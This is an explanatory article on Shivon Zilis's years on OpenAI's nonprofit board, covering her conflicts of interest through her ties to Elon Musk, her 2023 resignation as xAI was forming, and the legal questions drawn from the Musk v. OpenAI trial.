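# Shivon Zilis on OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2020 to 2023, and her resignation

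## How did Zilis come to sit on OpenAI's board, and what did she do there?

Shivon Zilis is a Canadian technology investor and executive who sat from 2020 to early 2023 on the board of OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controlled the company behind ChatGPT. She had advised OpenAI since 2016. For most of those years she also worked for Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left the same board in 2018, started a competing AI company in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. She and Musk have four children. Most of what the public knows about her work as a director comes from her testimony in that lawsuit, Musk v. OpenAI, on May 6, 2026. She testified under oath, but the events were several years old and she had close personal ties to the plaintiff. OpenAI's tax returns and announcements provide some of the missing details.

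### The board and what it controlled

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to make sure artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans, benefits everyone. Altman later became chief executive, Brockman is now president, and Sutskever was chief scientist for years. Musk supplied much of the early money. OpenAI (2025) put his pledge at $1 billion in its answer to his lawsuit. He is suing over about $38 million in donations.

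As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to sell, which made it harder to raise the billions it expected to spend on computing. It therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) announced on March 11, 2019. Investors and employees could earn a return from the subsidiary, but only up to a cap. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Any returns beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

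The nonprofit kept control through a company in between. A general partner runs a limited partnership, and the general partner of OpenAI LP was OpenAI GP LLC, which the OpenAI nonprofit owned outright. The nonprofit's directors therefore had authority over the whole business, however much outside money came into it. OpenAI also announced two rules about the directors' own finances. Only a minority of them could hold a stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests might clash with the mission. On questions of money against mission, then, the last word belonged to directors with no money in the company. By 2023 OpenAI had several more subsidiaries, all of them still under the nonprofit. (The charity has since become the OpenAI Foundation, and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, has a board of its own.)

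Musk left the nonprofit's board in February 2018. ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI said at the time that his departure would prevent conflicts of interest, because he was recruiting AI talent for self-driving technology at Tesla, his electric car company. But in court OpenAI has argued that he left after the other founders refused him full control. Musk filed one lawsuit, dropped it in June 2024, and filed the present one in federal court that August. He mainly claims that Altman and Brockman broke a charitable trust by using OpenAI's assets, which they held for a public purpose, for private gain.

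### From investor to go-between

Zilis told the court that she became interested in AI at 13, when she read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, about a world in which machines surpass human intelligence. She read it ten to fifteen times. In 2012, after Yale and a first job at IBM, she became a founding partner of Bloomberg Beta, a venture fund backed by the financial data company Bloomberg, and specialised in AI start-ups there.

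In OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered Zilis the job of chief operating officer. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site that covered her testimony at length, reported that she declined because she saw little sense in the job when OpenAI had no applications or products yet. She was interested in the mission, though, and offered to advise for ten hours a week without pay. According to Fortune (2026), her advisory work began in 2016.

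She met Musk through OpenAI and went on to work at three of his companies. At Tesla, she was a project director for the Autopilot driving system and the chip design team. She also directed operations and special projects at the brain-implant company Neuralink, and worked at the rocket company SpaceX. She described working 80 to 100 hours a week to find and clear bottlenecks. By 2017, she was working mostly for Musk's companies and spending only a few unpaid hours on OpenAI.

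Zilis's connection to both sides made her useful in August and September 2017, when the founders were trying to work out how to pay for the computing power that AGI would need. They considered many structures for OpenAI, some of which Zilis called crazy. Brockman and Sutskever favoured a B-corp, a for-profit company with a commitment to a public purpose, though OpenAI maintains that they would have stayed with a nonprofit if it could have raised enough money. Zilis told Sutskever about Musk's idea of joining OpenAI to Tesla.

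In *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*, Luciano-Adams (2026) quoted Zilis on how she acted as a go-between for Musk and the other founders. Some subjects were too delicate for a text message, and the other founders wanted to reach Musk when he had time to think and was in a good mood. Zilis saw him often enough at work to pick the moment. She said of the founders, "They were kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes." She also often told Musk and Sam Teller, another Musk employee, about her conversations with the other founders.

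Zilis testified that she wanted the parties to agree on as much as they could, while *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI's published reply to Musk's court filings, describes her as his liaison to OpenAI. By the company's account, the talks on a for-profit failed in September because the others would not give Musk absolute control. In early October, Zilis then brought Brockman and Sutskever his terms for continuing as a nonprofit, which included two more board seats for him. Musk also wanted the pair to stay for two years and not to recruit OpenAI's employees if they later left, but they never agreed to that.

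OpenAI's label fits the October exchange, in which she was carrying one side's demands. It fits less well with the weeks before, when the other founders were using her to get Musk to listen to them. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and has a reason to portray her as being on his side. The two accounts agree on the outcome. Zilis testified that none of the plans won over all four founders, and that the talks petered out in 2018 in what she called a "weird halfway breakup." Altman, Brockman and Sutskever kept the nonprofit for the time being and remained interested in a for-profit arm. Musk had stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in 2017, but he kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020.

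### The invitation and its date

Zilis stayed on as an adviser to OpenAI after Musk left, sometimes passing him news of the company, and at some point Altman asked her to join the board. She testified that she accepted because few people in the world were interested in pursuing AGI for the benefit of humanity, and she wanted to be part of that effort. She had known the organisation almost from its beginning and considered Altman a friend, and OpenAI was still on speaking terms with Musk. Those ties make the invitation less odd than it looks in hindsight, given that she worked for Musk and he had left so recently.

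Zilis and most press accounts date her appointment to 2020, but OpenAI had already named her as a director when it announced OpenAI LP on March 11, 2019. In November 2024, Musk added her to his lawsuit as a fellow plaintiff. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) describes her as suing on OpenAI's behalf "as a member of OpenAI, Inc."

The dates are hard to reconcile by supposing that Zilis became a member in 2019 and a director in 2020. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit explained that its members are simply the people serving as its directors at the time. In its return for 2020, it had answered "No" to the question of whether it had members. Under either answer, Zilis could not have been a member in 2019 without being a director.

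The case for the earlier date therefore rests on the 2019 announcement, which is good evidence. It lists eight directors, including Zilis, and a footnote gives the list as the board's membership as of that day. Brockman and Sutskever, both directors, helped write the announcement and should have known who else was on the board.

More sources point to 2020. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compared the announcement with archived copies of OpenAI's website and found that the homepage published the same day listed Sue Yoon as a director and not Zilis. Yoon, who had joined in 2018, wrote on her LinkedIn profile that she left in November 2019. In the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, OpenAI listed Yoon and not Zilis for 2019, then Zilis and not Yoon for 2020. The announcement and the 2019 return each list eight directors, and the only difference is that the announcement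 has Zilis in place of Yoon.

Serving for only part of 2019 probably doesn't explain Zilis's absence from that year's return, since OpenAI usually listed people who served partial years. It listed Musk for 2018, when he served less than two months, and Zilis for 2023, with a term that ended on February 25. (The press reported her departure in late March.) But the returns are not a perfect record. OpenAI omitted Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, from its 2018 return, although Loeber found that Hoffman's own profile lists him as joining that March.

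Zilis most likely joined the board in 2020, or at the earliest in the last weeks of 2019, after Yoon had left. Loeber wondered whether the March 2019 list was just a mistake. OpenAI may instead have already chosen Zilis and named her too soon, which would explain why the two lists differ by exactly one seat, but that is a guess. Neither OpenAI nor Zilis seems to have published the date her term began.

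### Her work as a director

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists Zilis as working ten hours a week, the same number she had once offered to work for free, and receiving $200,000, or roughly $385 an hour. It lists three hours a week and no pay for each of the four other outside directors: Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

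ProPublica's figures show her pay falling to $100,000 in 2021, $75,000 in 2022 and nothing in 2023. The 2021 and 2022 payments came from a related OpenAI entity, not the charity itself. OpenAI did not specify in the 2020 return what the money was for. The extra hours suggest that she kept advising while she served on the board.

Her pay may also have affected her formal status. OpenAI counted four of its eight voting directors in 2020 as independent. On this tax form, independence depends largely on what a director earns from the organisation. OpenAI did not name the four, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees, and Zilis was the only one of the other five directors on the payroll. She was therefore probably the one outside director whom OpenAI did not classify as independent. If so, the reason would have been her income from OpenAI, not any connection to Musk.

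The most important decision Zilis took part in was on the 2023 agreement with Microsoft, which invested $10 billion and obtained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. She voted for the agreement, as she had for a multibillion-dollar Microsoft deal in 2021. Musk alleges in his lawsuit that the 2023 agreement was a key part of the breach of trust, which made her vote awkward for him at trial.

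It was also a little awkward for Zilis, who testified, according to Luciano-Adams, that she came to share Musk's concern about Microsoft's growing investments, which he thought suggested that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. She may have changed her mind after the vote. If she already shared his concern when she voted, she approved a deal that deepened the dependence she feared. That need not have been inconsistent, since a director can dislike relying on one investor and still conclude that the organisation needs the money. But we might then expect some sign of reluctance from the time, and the press accounts of her testimony contain none.

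She openly criticised Altman's candour with the board. She complained that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors first. She also raised concerns about a proposal for OpenAI to make a large energy supply agreement with Helion Energy, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion, which they disclosed to the board, and they did not vote on the approval.

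Zilis was troubled by the deal itself and did not accuse the two men of hiding their stakes. According to Local News Matters, she found the deal "super out of left field," unlike anything else the board had considered, and a major bet on a technology that Helion had not yet shown to work at scale. It gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. She also thought the board's discussions of it lacked candour and substance.

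Zilis herself gave part of the argument for the Helion deal when she told the court that people expected electric power to become the main limit on building larger AI models. An AI company that expects this has an ordinary business reason to talk to unproven energy suppliers. Brockman testified that the deal is a "non-binding" roadmap for future agreements. If the directors were considering something equally loose, "major bet" is too strong, though it is unclear whether he was describing the same version of the proposal that they saw.

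Neither reply answers her complaint about candour. Abstaining removes interested directors' votes, but they may still have helped bring the proposal to the board, and the other directors may still depend on them for information about it, especially when the interested directors are the chief executive and the president. If the discussion was as thin as Zilis remembered, the abstentions did not fix that. Neither Local News Matters nor Luciano-Adams reported how she voted on Helion, or whether she raised her doubts with the other directors at the time.

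## What conflicts of interest did her ties to Musk create, and how did the board handle them?

Zilis's ties to Musk gave her a conflict of interest. The law allows directors of American charities to have such conflicts as long as they handle them properly. Directors usually have other jobs, and many have employers, friends or investments with some stake in what the charity does.

### What a director owes

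The central obligation is the duty of loyalty. Directors must put the organisation's interests, which in a charity include its charitable purpose, before their own and anyone else's. This duty also means they may not share confidential information about its plans, finances or staff for another person's benefit unless the organisation allows it.

Disclosure means telling the other directors about a conflict in enough detail for them to judge how serious it is. Directors should reveal what their colleagues would want to know before relying on their votes or speaking freely in front of them, but they need not reveal their whole private lives. Recusal means staying out of a decision where one has a conflict. Altman and Brockman did both over Helion by telling the board about their stakes and not voting.

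Recusal works well for a conflict like that one, which concerned a single deal. It works less well when the conflict involves a person with an interest in much of what the organisation does. It also does little to protect confidentiality, because a director who skips the vote may already have read the papers.

In 2019, OpenAI announced two rules for its directors' finances, but they covered only directors with a stake in the for-profit partnership. They would not have addressed Zilis's conflict, which came from her ties to Musk, a former co-founder who, according to evidence at the trial, had considered investing in the for-profit and declined.

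### Her jobs at Musk's companies

Zilis's employment mainly raises questions of loyalty and recusal. If a matter before the board affected one of Musk's companies, she would have been deciding it while working for the other party. Altman and Brockman almost certainly knew of this tie, since she testified that she met Musk through them. A CNN article that Wang included in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Musk described her in court as a senior adviser and "chief of staff." She also praised Musk publicly. Fortune (2022) quoted her reply, apparently written before 2021, to a California politician who had attacked Musk and Tesla, in which she said of Musk, "there's no one I respect and admire more."

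How serious the conflict was depends on whether Musk's companies competed with OpenAI. Zilis told the court that Tesla's AI staff worked on practical applications, such as self-driving and the chips for it, while OpenAI did fundamental research that it hoped would lead to AGI. That is a fair distinction between their products, but the two companies still wanted to hire the same people. OpenAI said in 2018 that Musk's departure from the board would remove a potential conflict of interest as Tesla focused more on AI. If that was a good reason for Musk to leave, it was also a reason to be cautious about giving a seat to one of his executives two years later.

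Still, Zilis did not own Musk's companies, and an employee's conflict is usually milder than an owner's. Reports of the trial don't mention any board vote during her term that directly involved one of those companies, so she may never have needed to recuse herself over them.

### The "close and friendly" messages

Zilis was also Musk's adviser and his source of news about OpenAI, a role that could conflict with a director's duty of confidentiality. The best-known evidence is a text exchange from February 2018, when Musk resigned from the board. According to Luciano-Adams, Zilis asked Musk whether he wanted her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI, "to keep info flowing," or to begin distancing herself. She warned that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. In CNN's version of the text, she also asks for guidance on "how to do right by you."

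Musk chose "close and friendly." He added that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla and expected more to join over time without active recruiting. In another exchange, on the day Musk resigned, Zilis suggested that he might be able to get Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to move to Tesla. Musk speculated that OpenAI would have "little chance" of being a serious force if he focused on building an AGI lab at Tesla.

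Zilis asked the "close and friendly" question in 2018, when she was an informal adviser to OpenAI and an employee of Musk's. She did not yet owe OpenAI a director's duties, so these messages are not evidence that she broke them. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) brings up the question right after describing Musk's work on xAI in 2023, so a reader could easily think that she asked it as a director.

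Her words do show that she was on Musk's side at the time, or at least that she wanted his instructions. Zilis gave the court a gentler interpretation, saying she was asking whether Musk, "in his heart of hearts," wanted to continue with OpenAI. He and the other founders were still meeting and intended to stay friendly, and he was still donating. Her account explains why she asked whether to stay close or withdraw, but it is less convincing about the phrase "to keep info flowing," which describes something Musk would get out of her staying.

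Her suggestion about Sutskever is harder to explain as an effort to keep the founders together. Zilis said the Tesla AGI lab "was an idea on paper" and that Musk didn't build it. That is a good reason to think the plan did OpenAI little harm, but she was still offering to help with it.

Altman invited her to join the board some time after this exchange. He knew that she worked for and talked to Musk, and he may have seen that as an advantage. It is much less clear whether he knew that she had asked Musk how to do right by him, or that she had proposed recruiting OpenAI's chief scientist. If he didn't know, he was judging her suitability without some of the most relevant facts, and she was the obvious person to tell him.

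### The twins and the disclosure of July 2022

Zilis's family tie to Musk mainly raises a question of disclosure. Unlike her employment, it began after she joined the board. She testified that toward the end of 2020 Musk, who was encouraging everyone around him to have children, offered to be a sperm donor. She accepted because health problems had interrupted her plans to become a mother in a more conventional way. She gave birth to twins, conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in November 2021.

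Zilis and Musk had agreed on "complete confidentiality" about who her children's father was, and CNN reported that she signed a confidentiality agreement. She did not tell the OpenAI board, or even her own father. In court she explained that being close to Musk brings "insane" security risks, and that it made no sense to burden the children with them, especially if he was only a donor.

That is a serious reason for keeping the secret from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from eight or so fellow directors, whom she could have asked to keep it confidential too. The agreement made matters worse by obliging her to Musk to stay silent about something that her obligation to OpenAI required her to disclose. She could have asked him to make an exception for the board. If he refused, she could have told the directors that she had a personal conflict involving Musk without mentioning the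 children, or given up her seat.

The board already knew that Zilis worked long hours for Musk, but having children with him added to her conflict of interest. It gave her a personal stake in his welfare and goodwill, and a tie to him that, unlike a job, usually lasts for life. Her fellow directors had no way of guessing this, and they might reasonably have spoken less freely about Musk in front of her had they known.

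The secret came out when Business Insider, a news site, called Zilis to say it was about to report who the father was. She testified that the site had obtained sealed court documents, illegally in her view. She then told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, according to her testimony as reported by Local News Matters. Fortune was already covering the story on July 6, so she told them at most a few days before the news was public, and about eight months after the birth.

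Brockman, however, testified that he learned from the press that Musk was the father. Both accounts could be true if he saw the story before Zilis spoke to him. By either account, she disclosed the tie only because a news organisation was about to report it or already had.

### Why the board let her stay

Zilis testified that the board considered whether she should remain a director and decided that she could. According to Luciano-Adams, Brockman said that other directors wanted to remove her, but that he and Altman voted to let her stay. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said.

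Two votes would not normally have been enough. The board had eight voting directors in 2020, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, joined in late 2021. Unless the board had shrunk considerably by July 2022, other directors must have supported Zilis, abstained, or not forced a formal vote. Brockman's account identifies two of the people who backed her but doesn't explain how the decision passed. It also comes from a journalist's summary of his testimony, and the journalist may have used "voted" more loosely than board minutes would.

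The board seems to have gotten its information largely from Zilis. Brockman testified that she told the board she had conceived through IVF and that her relationship with Musk was "entirely platonic." CNN reported that the board let her stay because of this assurance.

The accuracy of Zilis's assurance that the relationship was platonic depends on what she was describing. She testified to a romantic "one-off" with Musk around the time they met in 2016, followed by friendship and then work. "Platonic" could have been true of the relationship as it stood in 2022, or of how the twins were conceived, but not of the whole relationship. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Musk's own lawyer as calling it "at times a romantic relationship," though the lawyer was speaking four years later and gave no dates.

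The board also gave this distinction more weight than it deserved. Musk was the father of her children whether or not they were romantically involved, and a platonic co-parent can have as strong a reason to favour him as a romantic partner could. The board would have done better to ask what she would do if his interests conflicted with OpenAI's.

There were decent reasons to keep Zilis on the board in July 2022. Musk had not yet started xAI, so her conflict involved a former co-founder who occasionally competed with OpenAI for staff, not the owner of a competing laboratory. She also knew OpenAI well, and removing her would have punished her for keeping a secret for understandable reasons.

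The two directors known to have supported her were poorly placed to judge her conflicts of interest. Brockman said he had been her friend for more than a decade, and she considered Altman a friend too. They were also relying on her word, although she had just kept an important fact from them.

Reports of the testimony mention trust in Zilis but no formal safeguards. Wang likewise reported that Brockman trusted her to manage any conflict. The board could have asked her to promise in writing not to discuss OpenAI with Musk, asked her to recuse herself from anything involving him or his companies, or limited what she saw about recruitment. Neither Brockman nor Zilis seems to have mentioned any such measure in court, though doing so would have helped them both. Without such safeguards, managing conflicts was largely up to her, and the other directors would have had trouble telling whether she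 was succeeding.

### Was she Musk's informant?

OpenAI's lawyers presented Zilis as an ally who kept doing Musk's bidding from inside the company. William Savitt, one of the lawyers, told reporters that her relationship with Musk put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did." OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes messages that appeared to show Zilis, then a board member, keeping Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left.

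When a lawyer asked whether funnelling information to Musk was part of her job while she was a director, Zilis answered, "Certainly not." She also testified, more broadly, that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk at all once she was on the board.

Zilis's conduct before she became a director is not really in dispute. She acknowledged passing Musk news of OpenAI both during the 2017 talks and after he left the board. This was not necessarily disloyal, because the other founders had often wanted her to talk to him for them. Whether it was disloyal depends on whether they knew what she was telling him, and the February 2018 messages suggest that they didn't know all of it.

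The press reports contain much less evidence about her years as a director. CNN concluded from the trial evidence that she served as a conduit until Musk started his own AI company in 2023, but the message it quotes about keeping information flowing is from 2018. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy produced documents showing that Musk knew about the creation of the for-profit subsidiary and was "supportive in spirit." The documents do not show that a director leaked the decision to him, and OpenAI announced the subsidiary publicly in March 2019, probably before Zilis joined the board.

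OpenAI had good reason to look for stronger evidence, because showing that Musk knew early what it was doing would support its argument that he sued too late. MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company was pressing both Musk and Zilis to hand over more of their communications. Eddy later cross-examined Zilis at length, comparing her answers with her earlier deposition. If OpenAI had found a message from 2020 to 2023 in which Zilis gave Musk confidential board business, Eddy would presumably have made it the centre of the cross-examination, and reporters would have quoted it.

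This counts in Zilis's favour, but not decisively. She saw Musk often, and she had testified that some subjects were better raised with him in person than by text. Conversations at work or at home would leave no written record. In a ruling on what the jury could hear, the judge considered the relationship "highly relevant" both to Zilis's credibility and to her role as a conduit. The judge did not find that Zilis had leaked anything as a director.

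Zilis's votes are better evidence of her independence from Musk than her denials are. She approved both Microsoft deals, including the 2023 one that Musk attacks in his lawsuit. A director carrying out his wishes would probably have objected, although he did not criticise the 2023 deal heavily until later. A director who votes independently can also still disclose too much.

Asked whether her loyalties were divided between Musk and OpenAI, Zilis said that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity." That doesn't quite answer the question, although it is close to the mission of the OpenAI nonprofit, which its directors are supposed to serve. A director who believed that Musk's involvement was good for humanity could tell him OpenAI's secrets with a clear conscience, but would still breach the duty of confidentiality.

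While Zilis was a director, Altman also asked for her help with Musk. On February 9, 2023, he texted her to ask whether it would be a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon," according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Secretly Texted Musk's Baby Mama for Help*. Her term ended sixteen days later, according to OpenAI's tax return. Altman had known about the twins for seven months when he sent the text, and he was still using her closeness to Musk.

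## Why did Zilis resign in March 2023, and what did leaving change?

Zilis left OpenAI's board because Musk was starting a competing company and planned to hire OpenAI's staff for it. She messaged a friend to say so in February 2023, the same month Altman asked for her help with Musk. The public didn't see the messages until the trial in May 2026. She probably left in late February, not in March as most accounts say.

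### Her reason for leaving

The fullest account of the messages comes from a Washington Post article that SarkariForms republished. "Have to resign OpenAI board btw," Zilis wrote, because Musk's "effort has become well known." The friend asked whether she was all right. Zilis replied that when the father of your babies starts a competitor and will recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done." She was "bummed" to give up "a nice way to maintain contribution while raising kids." She added that Musk had apologised for causing her to lose friends. The friend suggested that he put her on the board of "the new thing."

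These messages are better evidence of her motives than her court testimony three years later, because she wrote them to a friend while she was deciding, about eighteen months before Musk filed his federal lawsuit. They also count against the idea that Musk had planted her on the board and was now calling her back, since she was sorry to go and thought his plans had left her no choice.

Zilis wrote that she had to resign because Musk's effort had "become well known." According to the Post, Altman had by then discovered that Musk was planning a rival and poaching staff. Her wording may mean, less flatteringly, that she would have stayed as long as nobody at OpenAI knew. But in her next message she gave the competition and the recruiting as the reason, which suggests that she saw the conflict itself as the problem.

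In 2023, outsiders could only guess why Zilis had resigned. The Information, a technology news site, reported her departure on March 23, relying on one unnamed person and her LinkedIn profile. It noted that Musk had been criticising OpenAI, lately for limiting what ChatGPT would say. Benzinga's *Mother Of Musk Twins Resigns From OpenAI* repeated speculation that she left because of a dispute between Musk and Altman, and asked in its headline whether Musk was going after ChatGPT.

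Other commentators attributed her resignation to the twins, a poor guess since the board had known about them for months and had let her stay. In November 2023, Loeber's timeline still listed her reasons as unknown. A reader replied beneath it, citing the news site Semafor, that she had left only after Musk ended Twitter's contract with OpenAI and began attacking the company.

Zilis could have stayed on the board while her boss criticised OpenAI in public, even if meetings became uncomfortable, but staying was much harder to justify once he was building a competitor. People who guessed that she left over a quarrel were close, but they overlooked the competitor, which matters most for a director.

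### The order of events

Some dates for the first half of 2023 are better sourced than others. In the table, "documented" means the date comes from an official filing, a message shown in court or a publication from the time, and "reported" means it comes from a personal profile or someone's later account.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hoffman leaves the board | Reported: his LinkedIn profile. The news came out in March |
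| January 23 | OpenAI and Microsoft announce their new agreement | Documented: the companies' announcements |
| By February | Musk is recruiting from OpenAI | Reported: a press account of the trial. Zilis's texts mention it as a plan |
| February | Zilis tells a friend that she has to resign | Documented: texts shown at trial |
| February 25 | Zilis's term ends | Documented: OpenAI's tax return. Other sources give March |
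| March 9 | Musk incorporates X.AI in Nevada | Documented: state filing |
| March 23 | The Information reports that Zilis has left | Documented as the date of the news, not of her resignation |
| July 12 | Musk launches xAI publicly | Documented: the company's announcement |
| July 13 | Will Hurd leaves the board | Reported: Loeber's timeline |

xAI's founding date is well established. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, the Nevada filing lists Musk as the only director and Jared Birchall as secretary, and authorises 100 million shares. Reporters found the filing five weeks later. According to IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023), the documents surfaced on a Friday in mid-April, soon after Musk had called for a general pause in AI development.

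The date of Zilis's departure is less certain. Her LinkedIn profile gives March 2023, as does the complaint she and Musk filed in 2024, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). But the complaint also gives March 2019 as the date she joined, about a year before she most likely did, so its dates for her are unreliable. Loeber put her resignation on March 23, the day the news broke. OpenAI's tax return gives February 25, which fits her February texts.

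If the return is right, Zilis left twelve days before xAI legally existed. In that case, Wang was right about why she left but wrong that she stepped down after Musk launched the company. A resignation in early March is still possible, perhaps because she gave notice in February and the board took time to process it. An error of a week or two would change little, because her conflict of interest did not begin with xAI's incorporation.

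### Did she leave soon enough?

A director in Zilis's position has a serious conflict of interest as soon as she knows her employer is preparing to compete with the organisation. People plan a company, and often approach its first employees, before they register it. When Zilis texted her friend, Altman had already heard about Musk's effort. So she probably left after her conflict arose but before xAI was founded.

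The important question is how long Zilis knew of Musk's plan to launch a competitor before she resigned, and the trial evidence doesn't establish this. OpenAI alleged that she knew before the plan was public, according to the CNN article that Wang included in the live updates. Her own messages show that she knew in February, apparently while still a director, but neither they nor the press accounts of her testimony show when she found out.

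If Zilis learned of the plan a few days before she wrote to her friend, she behaved much as a director should. If she had known since the previous autumn, she was on the board when it approved the Microsoft agreement to finance OpenAI, while her employer was preparing to compete with OpenAI. She would have had access to OpenAI's finances and strategy when they were most useful to him. Her vote for the agreement counts in her favour here only if she already knew of his plans.

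Telling the other directors would have meant revealing her employer's plans, which she may have promised to keep secret. Recusal would not have been enough, because almost everything an AI laboratory's board discusses is relevant to a rival. Her only way to resolve the conflict without disclosing those plans was to resign promptly. Alnoor Ebrahim, a governance expert at Tufts University, told the Post about her earlier silence over the twins that when a director is unsure whether a conflict exists, "it's not up to you as the individual to decide." His point also applies to any weeks she spent deciding what to do about xAI.

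Leaving the board ended Zilis's conflict as a director, but like any former director, she still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information. CNN reported that she later held a senior role at xAI, but did not say when she took it or what she did there. xAI has since merged into SpaceX.

### Hoffman's conflict and Hurd's campaign

Hoffman left in the same few months and for a similar reason but, unlike Zilis, explained his departure publicly. According to Fortune (2025), he stepped down to avoid conflicts with Inflection, an AI start-up he had co-founded. Loeber described Hoffman's stated reason more broadly, as possible conflicts with his investments.

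Hoffman may have had less choice about leaving than his explanation suggests. The reader who commented on Loeber's timeline wrote, again citing Semafor, that Altman had forced Hoffman out. Musk's lawyers later submitted interviews to the court in which Hoffman suggested he was unhappy about resigning. The judge mentioned the interviews but did not decide why he left. The trial reports contain no similar sign that Altman pushed Zilis out, though he may not have needed to once he found out about Musk's plans.

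Zilis compares fairly well with Hoffman. He helped found Inflection in 2022 and stayed on OpenAI's board until at least January 2023. He had also sat on Microsoft's board since 2017, including while OpenAI negotiated billions of dollars of investment from Microsoft. If Zilis left within weeks of learning about a competitor, she was quick by this board's standards, but whether she did depends on when she learned.

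Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, had no such conflict. He left in July to run for president and dropped out in October. American charities may not take part in election campaigns, but their directors may run for office in their own names, so Loeber's commenter slightly overstated the rule in arguing that Hurd had to resign. Still, a presidential candidate would have found it awkward to keep his campaign separate from the charity.

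### Six directors in November

The board had nine members at the start of 2023 and six after Hurd left: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. It filled none of the three empty seats. The same commenter, citing reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, blamed a stalemate among the remaining directors over whom to appoint.

On November 17, 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and took Brockman off the board. Toner said in her deposition that the reasons included a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight", Local News Matters reported. OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman and Brockman. Altman was back as chief executive by the following Tuesday, and Toner and two other directors left the board.

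Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, or even one of them, had still been there. The arithmetic supports him only in part. Assume that a simple majority of all the directors decides and that the same four vote for removal:

| Departed directors still on the board | Size of board | Votes needed | Would four be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Yes |
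| One | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Two | 8 | 5 | No |
| All three | 9 | 5 | No |

Zilis's vote alone could not have saved Altman if the four directors who removed him had still voted together. But an additional director could have made a difference by changing a colleague's mind or by warning Altman.

It is also unclear which side Zilis would have taken. Her complaints about Altman's candour with the board resemble Toner's, but Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that she sent him a message of support after his removal. She told the court that her view of OpenAI later soured, partly because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had helped to restore Altman. She felt that the protection around the nonprofit's mission had somehow "lost its teeth." That complaint is about how Altman returned, and it doesn't show whether she would have voted to remove him.

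Even if Zilis had still been a director in November, she would have had to recuse herself from the vote on who should run OpenAI. She worked for Musk and had children with him, and his company was by then competing openly with OpenAI. Her resignation helped to shrink the board, but there is little reason to think it decided the vote.

### Suing on OpenAI's behalf

On November 14, 2024, about twenty months after Zilis resigned, Musk amended his lawsuit to add her and xAI as plaintiffs. Musk sued partly for himself, as a donor, while Zilis sued only derivatively, meaning on OpenAI's behalf, over harm that Altman and Brockman had allegedly done to it. Musk may have wanted her as a plaintiff because he had left the board before OpenAI created its for-profit arm, whereas she was a director when the board approved the 2023 Microsoft agreement. However, she had voted for that agreement.

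One of her claims was for self-dealing. Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code defines this as a transaction to which the charity is a party and in which at least one director has a material financial interest, unless the transaction qualifies for one of three exceptions. Subsection (c) restricts who may sue. California's Attorney General may do so. The charity itself may also sue, as may certain individuals, but only if the Attorney General is made a party to the case. Zilis failed to fit any of the categories for individuals:

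| Who may sue | Zilis's position |
|---|---|
| A member, in the charity's name | She stopped being a member in 2023 |
| A director | She resigned in 2023 |
| An officer | She was not one |
| A person to whom the Attorney General grants "relator status," or permission to sue | She had applied and was waiting for an answer |

Musk and Zilis based their right to bring the self-dealing claim on membership. On March 4, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument, holding that neither was currently a member and that past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law." She dismissed the claim without considering whether Altman or Brockman had done anything wrong.

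When Zilis resigned, she gave up the right to sue as a director. She also gave up the right to sue as a member, because OpenAI's members are its current directors. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a charity's director who sued while in office could continue the case after failing to win re-election. If Zilis had sued before resigning, she might have kept her standing.

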